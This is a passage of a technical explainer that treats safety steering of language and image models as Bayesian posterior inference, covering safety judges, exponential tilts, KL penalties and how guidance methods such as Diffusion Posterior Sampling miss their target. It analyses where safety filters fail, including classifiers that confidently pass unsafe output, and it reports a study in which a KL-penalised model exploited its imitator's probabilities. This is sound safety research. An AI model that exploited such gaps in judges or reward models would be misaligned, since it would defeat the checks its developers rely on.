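# Safety steering as approximate posterior inference, and where the approximation fails

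## Generative models, conditioning and inverse problems

Safety steering changes what a generative model produces so that harmful output becomes rarer. A developer might want a language model to give fewer instructions for making weapons, or an image model to draw fewer violent scenes. One can describe this task in Bayesian terms. The unsteered model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a safety judge, usually another neural network, assigns each output a probability of counting as safe. The steered model should produce each output with probability proportional to the product of these two probabilities. Imaging scientists solve problems of the same form when they combine a model of what pictures look like with a measurement from a camera or scanner, and they have worked out in some detail how the distributions that practical methods produce differ from the intended one.

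### How generative models produce text and images

A generative model learns a probability distribution from a large set of examples and then draws new examples from it. A neural network can easily assign a positive number to any picture, with larger numbers for more plausible pictures. But turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing each one by their total over all possible pictures, which nobody can compute for anything as large as a photograph. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the main families of generative model as different ways to avoid computing this total.

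Language models avoid normalizing over all possible texts by generating text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the vocabulary is small enough that making these probabilities add up to one is easy. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes generation as a loop in which a token is drawn at random according to these probabilities and appended to the text, until the draw yields a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Models of this kind are called autoregressive. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end token. If "No" has probability 0.2 as the first token, and the end token has probability 0.5 after it, then the one-word answer "No" has probability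 0.1. A model that chooses only the next token therefore still defines a distribution over finished texts, which are usually what a safety judge has to assess.

Diffusion models, a leading family of image generators, start from noise and work on the whole picture at once. In *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, Arruda, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compare the method to filming a picture as it dissolves into noise and then playing the film backwards. During training, a program mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε to get x_t = a·x₀ + b·ε. The factors a and b depend on the time t, and at the final time almost nothing of the picture remains. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in each mixture.

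That estimate also yields the score function, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which gives the direction in which a small change to a noisy picture raises its probability fastest. (This score is unrelated to the safety score that a classifier gives an output.) Computing it doesn't require the total over all pictures that normalizes the density, because the logarithm turns division by that total into subtraction of a constant, whose gradient is zero. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, each of which moves along the score and then adds a little fresh noise. Lai and colleagues explain that the method needs many levels of noise because real data fall into separate clusters, and a sampler that follows the score of the clean data alone seldom crosses the improbable regions between them. Adding noise to the data makes those regions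 more probable, which helps the sampler cross them.

Tweedie's formula relates the score to denoising. Moving a noisy picture along its score, by a step equal to the noise variance, gives (up to a known scaling) the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind it, weighted by their probability. This average may not resemble any clean picture. Suppose every clean value is either +1 or −1, equally often, and noise with standard deviation 1 has turned one of them into 0.2. The clean value was +1 with probability about 0.6 and −1 with probability about 0.4, so the average is about 0.2, which is not a possible clean value.

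The two families are only loosely divided by task. For instance, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) steers diffusion models that generate text.

### Bayes' rule and the normalising constant

To condition a model is to restrict or reweight its outputs in the light of some piece of information. Bayes' rule gives the exact recipe:

p(x | y) = p(x) · p(y | x) / Z

Here x is an output and y is the information, which statisticians call the observation. The prior p(x) is the distribution before conditioning, the likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of the observation if the output is x, and the posterior p(x | y) is the distribution after conditioning. The normalising constant Z is the sum of prior times likelihood over all x, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues,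 2025) applies the rule to text. The language model is the prior, and a trained network provides the likelihood by estimating how likely a text is to have a desired attribute. Z is then the probability that a text drawn from the unsteered model has the attribute.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Someone asks a language model about mixing household cleaners, and its answers fall into three kinds.

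| Kind of answer | Prior | Probability of counting as safe | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advice against mixing cleaners | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.789 |
| Detailed list of dangerous combinations | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.208 |
| Instructions for producing a toxic gas | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Total | 1.00 | | Z = 0.722 | 1.000 |

The gas instructions go from appearing in one answer in ten to about three in a thousand. The detailed list becomes less common but still appears, which may be what the developer wants, since some people ask because they need to know what to keep apart.

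Rejection sampling draws from this posterior exactly, without computing Z. The program generates an answer, keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise discards it and tries again. In the example, it keeps about 722 of 1,000 drafts, in the proportions shown in the last column. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes such filtering as the simplest way to simulate a steered language model. It also discusses a yes-or-no likelihood for a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get probability zero, and the probabilities of all other texts are multiplied by the same factor. Rejection sampling needs 1/Z drafts on average for each answer kept, which is 1.4 in the example but a million if only one draft in a million passes.

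Z can be computed by hand when there are only three kinds of answer, but summing over all possible texts is much harder. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, which puts it among the hardest counting problems, even when the only condition is that the text should end at a given length. The proof uses a model that writes a string of bits and then stops at once if the bits satisfy a given logical formula. Computing Z exactly for that length would therefore give the number of solutions to the formula. Estimating Z takes far less computation, since one can draw samples from the prior and average their likelihoods, but the estimate is unreliable when Z is very small.

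### Inverse problems

An inverse problem is the task of inferring an unknown cause from its known effect. Deblurring a photograph is the standard example. The forward direction, from scene to photograph, is easy. The lens blurs a sharp scene x and the sensor adds noise n, producing the photograph y = A(x) + n, where A is the blur. The inverse problem is to recover x from y.

Simply undoing the blur does not work. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) explain in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* that blurring shrinks fine detail almost to nothing, so reversing it multiplies both that detail and the fine-grained part of the noise by enormous factors. *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2025) applies direct inversion to barcodes. Noise at a level of 0.001 already spoils the recovered signal, and at 0.01 the deblurred barcode gives a worse impression of the original than the blurred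 one.

Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. In 1902, Jacques Hadamard defined a well-posed problem as one whose solution exists, is unique, and changes little when the data change little. Deblurring violates the third condition, and a measurement that destroys information violates the second as well. On a badly blurred number plate, an 8 and a B may both fit the photograph. The photograph alone cannot settle which is correct, but knowing that this position always holds a digit helps.

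A Bayesian method returns a distribution over sharp images. *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo Methods* (Janati, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use a diffusion model trained on ordinary images as the prior. The likelihood gives each candidate image x a weight of exp(−‖y − A(x)‖² / 2σ²), where y is the blurred photograph, A(x) is the candidate after blurring, and σ is the noise level in the photograph. At every noise level of the diffusion process, the posterior's score function is the prior's score plus a correction derived from the intermediate likelihood, which is the expected value of the finished image's likelihood given the noisy image.

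Posterior inference must weight each candidate by the prior as well as by how well it fits the observation. In Fourier phase retrieval, a method that reconstructs an image from the strengths of its spatial frequencies alone, an upside-down face fits the data exactly as well as an upright one, so the two have equal likelihood. A prior that covers only upright faces gives the upside-down one no weight, but according to *Beyond Best-of-k* (2026), existing methods commonly return both about equally often. Even a method that finds every plausible answer can get the weights wrong. Arruda and colleagues trained nine diffusion-based estimators to infer the four adjustable quantities that set a robot arm's posture from the position of its tip. All nine found the distinct postures that reach the same point, but they differed visibly in how closely their samples matched a reference posterior.

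### From a measurement to a safety judgement

Safety steering conditions on "this output is safe" instead of "the camera recorded this photograph", and the mathematics permits this substitution. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) treats the observation as a placeholder for a noisy measurement or any reward function. Janati and colleagues likewise require only a non-negative function that can be evaluated at any x. This function weights the prior and need not be a probability. The most common choice is the exponential tilt, which multiplies the prior by exp(reward / beta).

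Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) point out in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* that in imaging, the forward model and the noise law fix the likelihood, so the prior is the only modelling choice left. In safety steering, the base model supplies the prior, but no physical measurement process fixes the likelihood, so somebody has to construct it. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) uses a probability density over harmful images as a proxy for harmfulness. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* describes a method that assumes the training data split cleanly into a safe set and a much smaller unsafe one. Other methods learn from human ratings, which have no known noise law. Korbak and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 68 percent (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) and 72 percent (Ouyang and colleagues,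 2022) on judgements of language-model output.

*Image Deblending with Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses "blind" inverse problems, in which the measuring process is partly unknown and the method must infer it along with the image. Even then, the measurement came from one real scene, and the posterior expresses how much remains unknown about that scene. A steered language model has no hidden true answer to recover. Its posterior specifies the mixture of answers that the developer wants, so variety is part of the goal, whereas an imaging scientist would prefer a better measurement that reduced the variety.

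### KL divergence and its two directions

Comparing a steered model with its target requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For distributions p and q,

KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log(p(x) / q(x)) over outputs x drawn from p.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Their order matters because the divergence averages over only one of them. Let p be the target and q the distribution that the steered model produces. The forward divergence, KL(p ‖ q), averages over the target, so it heavily penalizes omissions. If the target contains a kind of answer that the steered model never gives, the forward divergence is infinite. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over the steered model's output. It penalizes output that the target makes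 rare or forbids, but penalizes omissions only lightly.

If a target is split evenly between two kinds of answer and a steered model gives one of them 99 percent of the time, the forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse divergence is 0.64, using natural logarithms. If the model gives the other answer only one time in a thousand, the forward divergence rises to 2.76, and it keeps growing as that answer becomes rarer. The reverse divergence never exceeds 0.69, even if the model stops giving that answer entirely.

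Both directions are in common use. Lai and colleagues show that ordinary training, which maximises the probability of the training data under the model, is the same as minimising the forward divergence from the data. Korbak and colleagues show that a standard method for fine-tuning language models on human preferences minimises the reverse divergence from an exponential tilt.

### A wrong target and a sampler that misses it

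Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view separates two easily confused failures. A developer can specify the wrong posterior, or specify the right one but fail to sample from it.

The household-cleaner example can go wrong in both ways. Suppose the judge rates the gas instructions 0.5 instead of 0.02 because they read like a chemistry lesson. The posterior then gives them 6.5 percent of answers, and a perfect sampler will return them at that rate. The target is wrong, here because the judge's rating is badly calibrated, meaning it does not match how often such answers are in fact safe. Now suppose the judge's ratings are right but the sampler returns only general advice. The sampler then fails to match a correct target, since the detailed list should have made up a fifth of the answers. This sampler would still score higher than the true posterior on a test that counted only safe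 answers, with an expected 95 percent against 85 percent.

One error can also mask another. When the faulty judge is combined with the faulty sampler, no gas instructions appear, so the output does not reveal that the judge would have accepted them. Arruda and colleagues note that checks on a scientific model's predicted data reflect both approximation errors and model errors, and that a method can even predict well by straying from the posterior of a wrong model. Zach and colleagues therefore build test problems for which a slower, reliable method can supply samples from the true posterior. They also replace the learned denoiser with a near-exact one to isolate the error from approximating the likelihood during generation. More computation does not correct a wrong target, and it does not always correct a sampler. Geyfman and colleagues prove that several common guidance methods, which adjust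 each generation step with an estimate of the intermediate likelihood, remain biased however much computation they use.

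## Safe generation as sampling from a posterior

Measuring how far a sampler misses its target requires an exact definition of the target. Developers who treat safe generation as posterior inference mostly use one of two targets, hard conditioning or the exponential tilt.

### Hard conditioning and the exponential tilt

Hard conditioning removes the unsafe outputs and keeps the safe ones in their old proportions:

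p*(x) = p(x) · b(x) / Z

Here b(x) is 1 if x is safe and 0 if it is not, so Z is the share of the prior's outputs that are safe. For the dialogue system that must never curse, b(x) is 1 if the text contains no curse words and 0 otherwise. Korbak and colleagues' printed formula swaps the two values, which would give a system that always curses. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* sets the same target for diffusion models that write text.

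Any distribution q that returns only safe outputs satisfies KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/Z) + KL(q ‖ p*). Of these distributions, p* therefore has the smallest KL divergence from the prior, log(1/Z).

The exponential tilt allows for degrees of safety. It uses a reward r(x), a number that is higher for better outputs:

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x) / beta) / Z

*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a target of this kind for images, with a penalty for an unsafe concept in place of the reward. If safe outputs have reward 0 and unsafe ones −1, the tilt multiplies an unsafe output's weight by exp(−1/beta), which is about 1/22,000 at beta = 0.1. This factor approaches zero as beta does, so hard conditioning is a limiting case of the tilt.

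### Why a KL penalty leads to the tilt

The tilt is also the solution to an optimisation problem that developers of language models already try to solve. Suppose a developer trains a model q only to maximise its expected reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best possible q then gives all its probability to the single text with the highest reward, or shares it among texts that tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base model, so that training maximises

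(average of r under q) − beta · KL(q ‖ p).

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, give a short proof that the tilt is the optimum. By definition, log p*(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/beta − log Z. Putting this into the formula for KL(q ‖ p*) gives

KL(q ‖ p*) = KL(q ‖ p) − (average of r under q) / beta + log Z.

Multiplying by beta and rearranging gives

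(average of r under q) − beta · KL(q ‖ p) = beta · log Z − beta · KL(q ‖ p*).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q equals p*. So the tilt is the only optimum, and any other model falls short by beta times its reverse KL divergence from the tilt.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is variational inference, which approximates an unwieldy posterior by the closest distribution in a manageable family, here the distributions that the neural network can represent. In their derivation, beta is 1 and the reward is never positive, so exp(r(x)) can serve as a probability. If r(x) is the log probability that text x is inoffensive, then Z is the probability that a random text from the base model is inoffensive. The training objective is a lower bound on log Z, and the gap between them is KL(q ‖ p*).

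They use this result to separate modelling, which means choosing the posterior, from inference, which means approximating it. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty and filtering a model's drafts can be two inference methods for the same target, so a developer can replace either with the other without changing what counts as good output. Korbak and colleagues also argue that matching a distribution matters more than maximising reward. Reward maximisation without the penalty degrades a model's text, while generative distributional control, which minimises a forward KL divergence and isn't reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with the penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops this into the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of distribution matching.

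The argument identifies the optimum of the objective, but actual training may stop well short of it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account leaves some observations unexplained, including the finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model during training. The tilt explains part of this. If rewards under the prior follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the tilt raises the average reward by s²/beta at a KL divergence of s²/(2·beta²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. But this calculation compares optima at different values of beta, whereas Bai and colleagues tracked models during training.

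### Three answers to one question

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* discusses a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a party or building a bomb. Older training relied on refusals for such questions, but OpenAI now trains its models to be as helpful as safety allows. Suppose a base model gives a full answer with probability 0.60, a partial answer with probability 0.30 and a refusal with probability 0.10, and the safety likelihoods of these answers are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, respectively.

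The products of prior and likelihood are 0.30, 0.27 and 0.10, which add up to Z = 0.67. Dividing by Z gives a posterior of about 0.45 for the full answer, 0.40 for the partial answer and 0.15 for the refusal. The full answer remains the most probable because it has the highest prior and the judge gives it only a mild penalty.

In the same example, the KL penalty makes always refusing score far worse than not steering at all. If the reward is the logarithm of the likelihood and beta is 1, the posterior scores log 0.67 = −0.40 on the training objective, and the unsteered model scores −0.45. A model that always refuses has a perfect reward of 0 but a KL divergence of log 10, so it scores −2.30.

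### Sampling the posterior step by step

Generative models build their outputs in steps, while the safety likelihood applies only to finished outputs. The intermediate likelihood connects the two. For an unfinished output s, written h(s), it is the average safety likelihood of the outputs that the base model might turn s into. To sample the posterior exactly, the sampler multiplies the probability of each possible next step by the intermediate likelihood of the result:

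p*(next step | s) = p(next step | s) · h(s with next step) / h(s)

Suppose that every full or partial answer in the example starts with "Sure" and every refusal with "Sorry". The base model writes "Sure" with probability 0.9, then continues to a full answer with probability 2/3 and a partial answer with probability 1/3. The intermediate likelihood of "Sure" is therefore (2/3)·0.5 + (1/3)·0.9 = 0.633, and that of "Sorry" is 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.57 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.67, gives the steered model a probability of 0.851 for "Sure" and 0.149 for "Sorry". After "Sure", the same rule gives the full answer a probability of 0.526 and the partial answer 0.474. The overall probability of the full answer is 0.851 · 0.526 = 0.448, exactly its posterior probability.

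The rule works for any number of steps because each step divides by the h that the previous step multiplied by. Over a whole output, these factors cancel, leaving only the last h and the first. The last is the safety likelihood of the finished output, and the first is Z, the average likelihood before anything has been generated.

Mathematicians call this construction Doob's h-transform. For language models, *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls h the optimal twist function and shows that its value for a partial text is, up to a constant factor, the average of its values after one more token. *D-DOIT* (2026) proves that the rule is exact for diffusion models over discrete symbols such as tokens. In image diffusion, each step is a small movement, so the gradient of log h replaces the ratio. *Training-Free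 Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) uses this gradient as the correction to the prior's score.

Diffusion models must meet a further condition because they start from random noise. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) note in *Are we really tilting?* that their guided process reaches the tilt if the starting noise is independent of the finished image. Otherwise some starting points lead to safer images than others, and an exact sampler has to draw the safer starting points more often. *DPRM* (2026) likewise distinguishes a random start, which the tilt generally changes, from a fixed one, which it doesn't. A language model avoids the problem because it always starts from a fixed prompt. If a sampler adds no noise after the start, each starting point leads to only one image, so reweighting the later steps has no effect.

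Computing h exactly is impractical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text with 100 tokens still to come has about 10^470 possible endings. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate h. According to Dandapanthula and Boffi, practitioners who steer diffusion models usually average over just a few sampled endings. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) examines the corresponding weight in the safety-aware denoiser for text. Computing this weight exactly would require a pass over most of the training set at every step, so the denoiser uses an approximation that lacks the theoretical safety guarantee.

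Errors in h change the output even when the judge is right. If the sampler in the example estimates h for "Sure" from the most likely ending alone and gets 0.5 instead of 0.633, refusals rise from 15 to 18 percent, even though every later step is exact.

### When a reward is a likelihood

So far, the safety weight has been a probability. Many reward models return an arbitrary number, so calling exp(r/beta) a likelihood needs justification. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, study updating a distribution by exponentiating a loss, which is a reward with its sign reversed. They prove that the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. One way to check this is to sum each candidate's weights over all possible observations and see whether the totals are equal,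 as they must be.

Safety steering can easily satisfy this condition. It uses only the observation "safe", so "unsafe" can take the remaining probability. If the reward has a maximum, subtracting it from every reward puts exp(r/beta) between 0 and 1 without changing the tilt. Almost any reward, shifted this way and divided by beta, can therefore be treated as the log of a probability. The theorem does not establish whether the weights are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies, so this must be tested empirically.

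If the weights do not match any such frequency, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior. It is a rule for choosing at random among actions, and its probabilities do not express beliefs. That description suits a steered model, which has no hidden fact to infer. But it also means that probability theory no longer fixes beta at 1, as it does with a true log-likelihood, so the developer has to choose a value and justify it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on such settings.

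Values of beta below 1 do have a simple interpretation when the likelihood is a real probability. Setting beta to 1/2 squares the likelihood, which is the same as requiring two independent judges to approve an answer, and beta = 1/10 requires ten. For the three answers, with the reward again equal to the log-likelihood, this gives:

| Target | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Unsafe output |
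|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% |
| beta = 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 26% |
| beta = 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 20% |
| beta = 1/10 | 0.003 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 5% |

The last column applies each answer's original safety likelihood to the new mixture. Safety improves as beta falls, but refusals become almost five times as common as in the prior. With an even smaller beta, the model would only refuse.

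A reward learned from human comparisons doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward of 3 has no fixed meaning. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by choosing a reference answer for each prompt and counting an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. This gives a likelihood of σ(r − r_ref). For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

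The choice between this likelihood and the raw reward matters a lot in practice. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With beta at 1, tilting by the raw reward favours the second answer by an extra factor of 10, although few people would notice the difference. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless, and found that the transformed rewards gave better results at every level of KL divergence.

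The transformation also changes what it means to add rewards. The sum of the log-likelihoods is the log probability that an answer is both helpful and harmless, provided that the two judgements are independent given the prompt and answer. With raw rewards, great helpfulness can make up for poor harmlessness. An answer with a 0.99 probability of being helpful and a 0.45 probability of being harmless gets about the same total raw reward as one with 0.9 for both. Under the transformed reward, the second answer's probability of being both helpful and harmless is 1.8 times as high.

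*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* uses an image-steering target with a similar weakness to the raw reward. The penalty is the log probability that an image shows the unsafe concept, so at a strength of 1 each image is weighted by one divided by that probability. An image with a probability of 0.0001 then counts for 100 times as much as one with 0.01. Weighting by the probability that the concept is absent would favour the first image by only about 1 percent. A sampler that matched this target perfectly would therefore strongly favour some images over others even when all of them are almost certainly harmless.

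### Why measure closeness by KL?

The tilt is optimal only because the objective uses KL divergence to measure departure from the base model. Moitra and colleagues stress that there is often no canonical choice of measure, and they compare KL with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Steering under KL changes how often each output occurs, whereas steering under a Wasserstein distance moves each output y of the base model to the x that maximises r(x) − lambda · ‖x − y‖², where lambda sets how heavily movement is penalised.

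They illustrate the difference with a base distribution on a line with two equal humps, centred at −2 and 2, and a reward that falls with the square of the distance from 2. With their settings, the KL tilt lowers the left hump's share from 50 to about 11 percent and shifts its centre to about −1.5. The Wasserstein version leaves half the outputs in the left group but moves each one halfway towards 2, so the group ends up centred on 0, where the base density is only about 3 percent of its peak.

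The tilt resembles choosing among a model's drafts, while the Wasserstein version resembles editing each draft into a similar but better one. Editing can yield a safe answer when none of the model's drafts is safe, but it can also produce text the model would almost never write, and it requires a sensible measure of distance between texts. The choice between the tilt and the Wasserstein version also affects which rewards a sampler can handle efficiently.

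One argument for KL is that it keeps independent parts of a reply independent under steering. Suppose a user asks two unrelated questions in one message, and the reward for the reply is the sum of the rewards for its two halves. Steering one half should then have no effect on the other. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that, within a broad family of measures called f-divergences, only KL guarantees this. They add that the argument does not hold when the parts interact. Harm often depends on such interactions, for example when two paragraphs are harmless separately but together make a working recipe.

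*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defends KL on safety grounds. KL heavily penalises a model for often doing something the base model almost never does, and the paper argues that alternatives such as total variation distance do much worse. But the protection is limited. If the base model gives an outcome a probability of one in a billion, a total variation limit of 0.01 lets the steered model raise it to 1 in 100, and a KL limit of 0.01 still lets it rise to about 1 in 1,250.

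Cohen and colleagues' main concern is that the base model only imitates the people whom the developer trusts. Suppose those people would never give a certain answer, but the imitation gives it one time in a thousand. The KL divergence from people to model is only 0.001, which counts as an excellent imitation in training. A steered model that matches the imitation exactly incurs no penalty, yet the KL divergence from the steered model to the people is infinite. Cohen and colleagues also prove, for an idealised Bayesian imitator, that an agent in an unprecedented situation can get nearly the maximum reward with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator. The upper bound on that divergence depends on how short a description of the goal and the situation can be, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data. When they fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty relative to an imitator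 of this general kind, the model exploited the probability that the imitator assigned to simple behaviours, with results that they call bad but not catastrophic.

### What exact sampling would guarantee

If the likelihood never exceeds 1, a perfect posterior sampler can make no output more than 1/Z times as probable as it was in the prior. A KL limit does not guarantee this. The bound holds even if the judge is wrong, so in the three-answer example, a kind of harm that the judge entirely fails to detect can become at most 1.49 times as frequent. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presented as a safer alternative to agents that maximise, relies on the same bound. It samples from, say, the top tenth of a trusted distribution, as ranked by an imperfect reward. This is hard conditioning with Z = 0.1, so it can make any undetected harm at most ten times as common.

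However, exact sampling does not make the output safe. In the example, it reduces the unsafe share only from 33 to 26 percent. In general, the safe share rises from Z to Z plus the variance of the likelihood under the prior divided by Z, so a judge who gives every answer the same rating leaves it unchanged. How serious the remaining 26 percent is depends on what the 0.5 rating for full answers means. If half of them contain a dangerous detail, a more careful judge could identify those answers, and hard conditioning would then remove them. But if the danger depends on who is asking, reading the answers more carefully will not help.

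Hard conditioning removes every output that the judge classifies as unsafe, but unsafe outputs that the judge misclassifies as safe can remain. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that provably keeps samples inside a region defined by a safety function. When that function came from a classifier, the classifier sometimes rated unsafe samples as safe with high confidence, so the filter did not activate.

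Any such guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. Zhao and colleagues note that every prompt has its own normalising constant, Z. Suppose that half of all prompts are harmless, with Z = 0.9, and half are hostile, with Z = 0.1. The limit on overlooked harms is then a factor of 1.1 for the harmless prompts and 10 for the hostile ones, and an average over everyday traffic hides the difference. Tilting prompts and answers together would cut the hostile prompts to a tenth of the total, but a developer can't choose what users ask. *DPRM* points out that tilting each context separately and then mixing the results need not give the same distribution as tilting everything together.

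The posterior is least useful for prompts where the prior assigns almost no probability to safe answers. Suppose that, given a cleverly worded request for something plainly dangerous, the base model complies with probability 0.98, answers partially with probability 0.019 and refuses with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the judge assigns a likelihood of 0.01 to the full answer, 0.9 to the partial answer and 1.0 to the refusal. Sampling from the exact posterior still produces the full answer 35 percent of the time, because the hundredfold penalty does not fully offset the prior's strong preference for complying.

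Hard conditioning would exclude that answer, but it keeps the prior's safe outputs in their old proportions. If most of these are garbled or cut off mid-sentence, most of the steered output will be too. Rejection sampling also becomes very slow when safe outputs are rare. If the prior contains no safe answer, Z is zero and the posterior does not exist. A developer can add a fixed refusal for such cases, but this changes the target distribution, because the refusal then appears far more often than the base model would have produced it.

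## Steering a diffusion model by its predicted end result

A diffusion model can sample its posterior if it follows the right score at every noise level. That score belongs to the noisy posterior, the distribution that results from drawing finished images from the posterior and adding noise to them. Under this distribution, a noisy image x_t has density p(x_t) · h(x_t) / Z, where p(x_t) is its density under the noisy prior and h is the intermediate likelihood. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient (written ∇) removes the constant Z:

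posterior score = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log h(x_t)

The trained model supplies the first term. The second, the guidance term, has to come from the safety judge and requires h(x_t), the average of the safety likelihood L over the clean images that could have produced x_t.

### Why nobody computes the average

The sampler has to run all its remaining steps to draw even one of the clean images that x_t might still become. Geyfman and colleagues calculate that drawing K finished images at each of N steps takes K·N(N − 1)/2 evaluations of the network. With 1,000 steps and 100 images per step, that is about 50 million evaluations for one picture, compared with 1,000 for unguided generation.

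Shortcuts can reduce this number, but no fast method can be accurate in every case. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues (2024) that posterior sampling is computationally intractable in the worst case, even with perfect knowledge of the prior's score. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) describes a popular group of these methods as moment matching. They replace the unknown distribution of finished images with a simple one that has the same mean, and sometimes a similar spread.

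### Diffusion Posterior Sampling, step by step

The simplest and most influential of these methods is Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023 for inverse problems. It replaces the range of finished images that x_t could become with a single image, their average. Each sampling step then works as follows.

1. The network estimates the score at x_t, and Tweedie's formula converts it into the average clean image, x̂ = (x_t + b² · score) / a. Here a and b are the factors by which training mixed picture and noise.
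2. The judge rates x̂ as if it were a finished image, which gives L(x̂).
3. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, finds how log L(x̂) would change with each pixel of x_t. The calculation runs back through the judge and then through the denoising network.
4. The sampler adds this gradient to the prior's score, takes an ordinary denoising step and starts again at the lower noise level.

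For a blurred photograph, the gradient pushes towards images that would match the photograph better after blurring. For safety, any differentiable judge works. The method needs no retraining and adds only one pass through the judge and one backward pass to each step. In practice, users also multiply the gradient by a tuned guidance strength.

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 3 equals (a/b²) · C · g, where g is the gradient of log L at x̂ and C is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x_t, a matrix that records how they vary. The push is therefore strongest along features that still vary among these images. If the images all share a background and differ only in what a person is holding, the guidance mainly changes that object. DPS uses the spread of the images to direct its push, but not to estimate how safe they are.

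### The plug-in error

DPS rates the average of the possible finished images, but the true intermediate likelihood is the average of their individual ratings, and the two can differ. Suppose that x_t can become either of two finished images with equal probability, one showing a man aiming a gun to the left and the other showing him aiming it to the right. The judge gives each a 0.1 probability of being safe, so the true intermediate likelihood is 0.1. But the average of the two images is a blurred double exposure in which no gun is recognisable. The judge rates this blur 0.9, so DPS uses 0.9 instead of 0.1.

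The gradient is also wrong. Let m describe the choice between the two images, from −1 (certainly left) through 0 (undecided) to 1 (certainly right), and suppose the judge scores the corresponding average at 0.9 − 0.8m². The true value of h is 0.1 for every m because both images are equally bad, so the correct guidance is zero. But the plug-in estimate is highest at m = 0, so DPS pushes the noisy image towards the point where the choice is undecided and the average is most blurred.

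An error like this can make steering produce less safe images than no steering at all. Suppose that half of the prior's images show the gunman and the other half are all the same street scene, which has a 0.6 probability of being safe. The plug-in estimate is correct for the street scene, because averaging identical images changes nothing. The exact posterior shows the gunman in 14 percent of images. A simplified sampler that chooses between gunman and street in one step, weighting them by the plug-in estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, shows the gunman in 60 percent. On average, only 30 percent of this sampler's images are safe, compared with 53 percent for the exact posterior and 35 percent for the unsteered model.

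The opposite error also occurs. If the judge tends to rate blurry pictures low, it may give a low rating to the average of two harmless images, and the sampler will then avoid both.

The sign of the error follows from the curvature of the likelihood. When the candidates lie close together,

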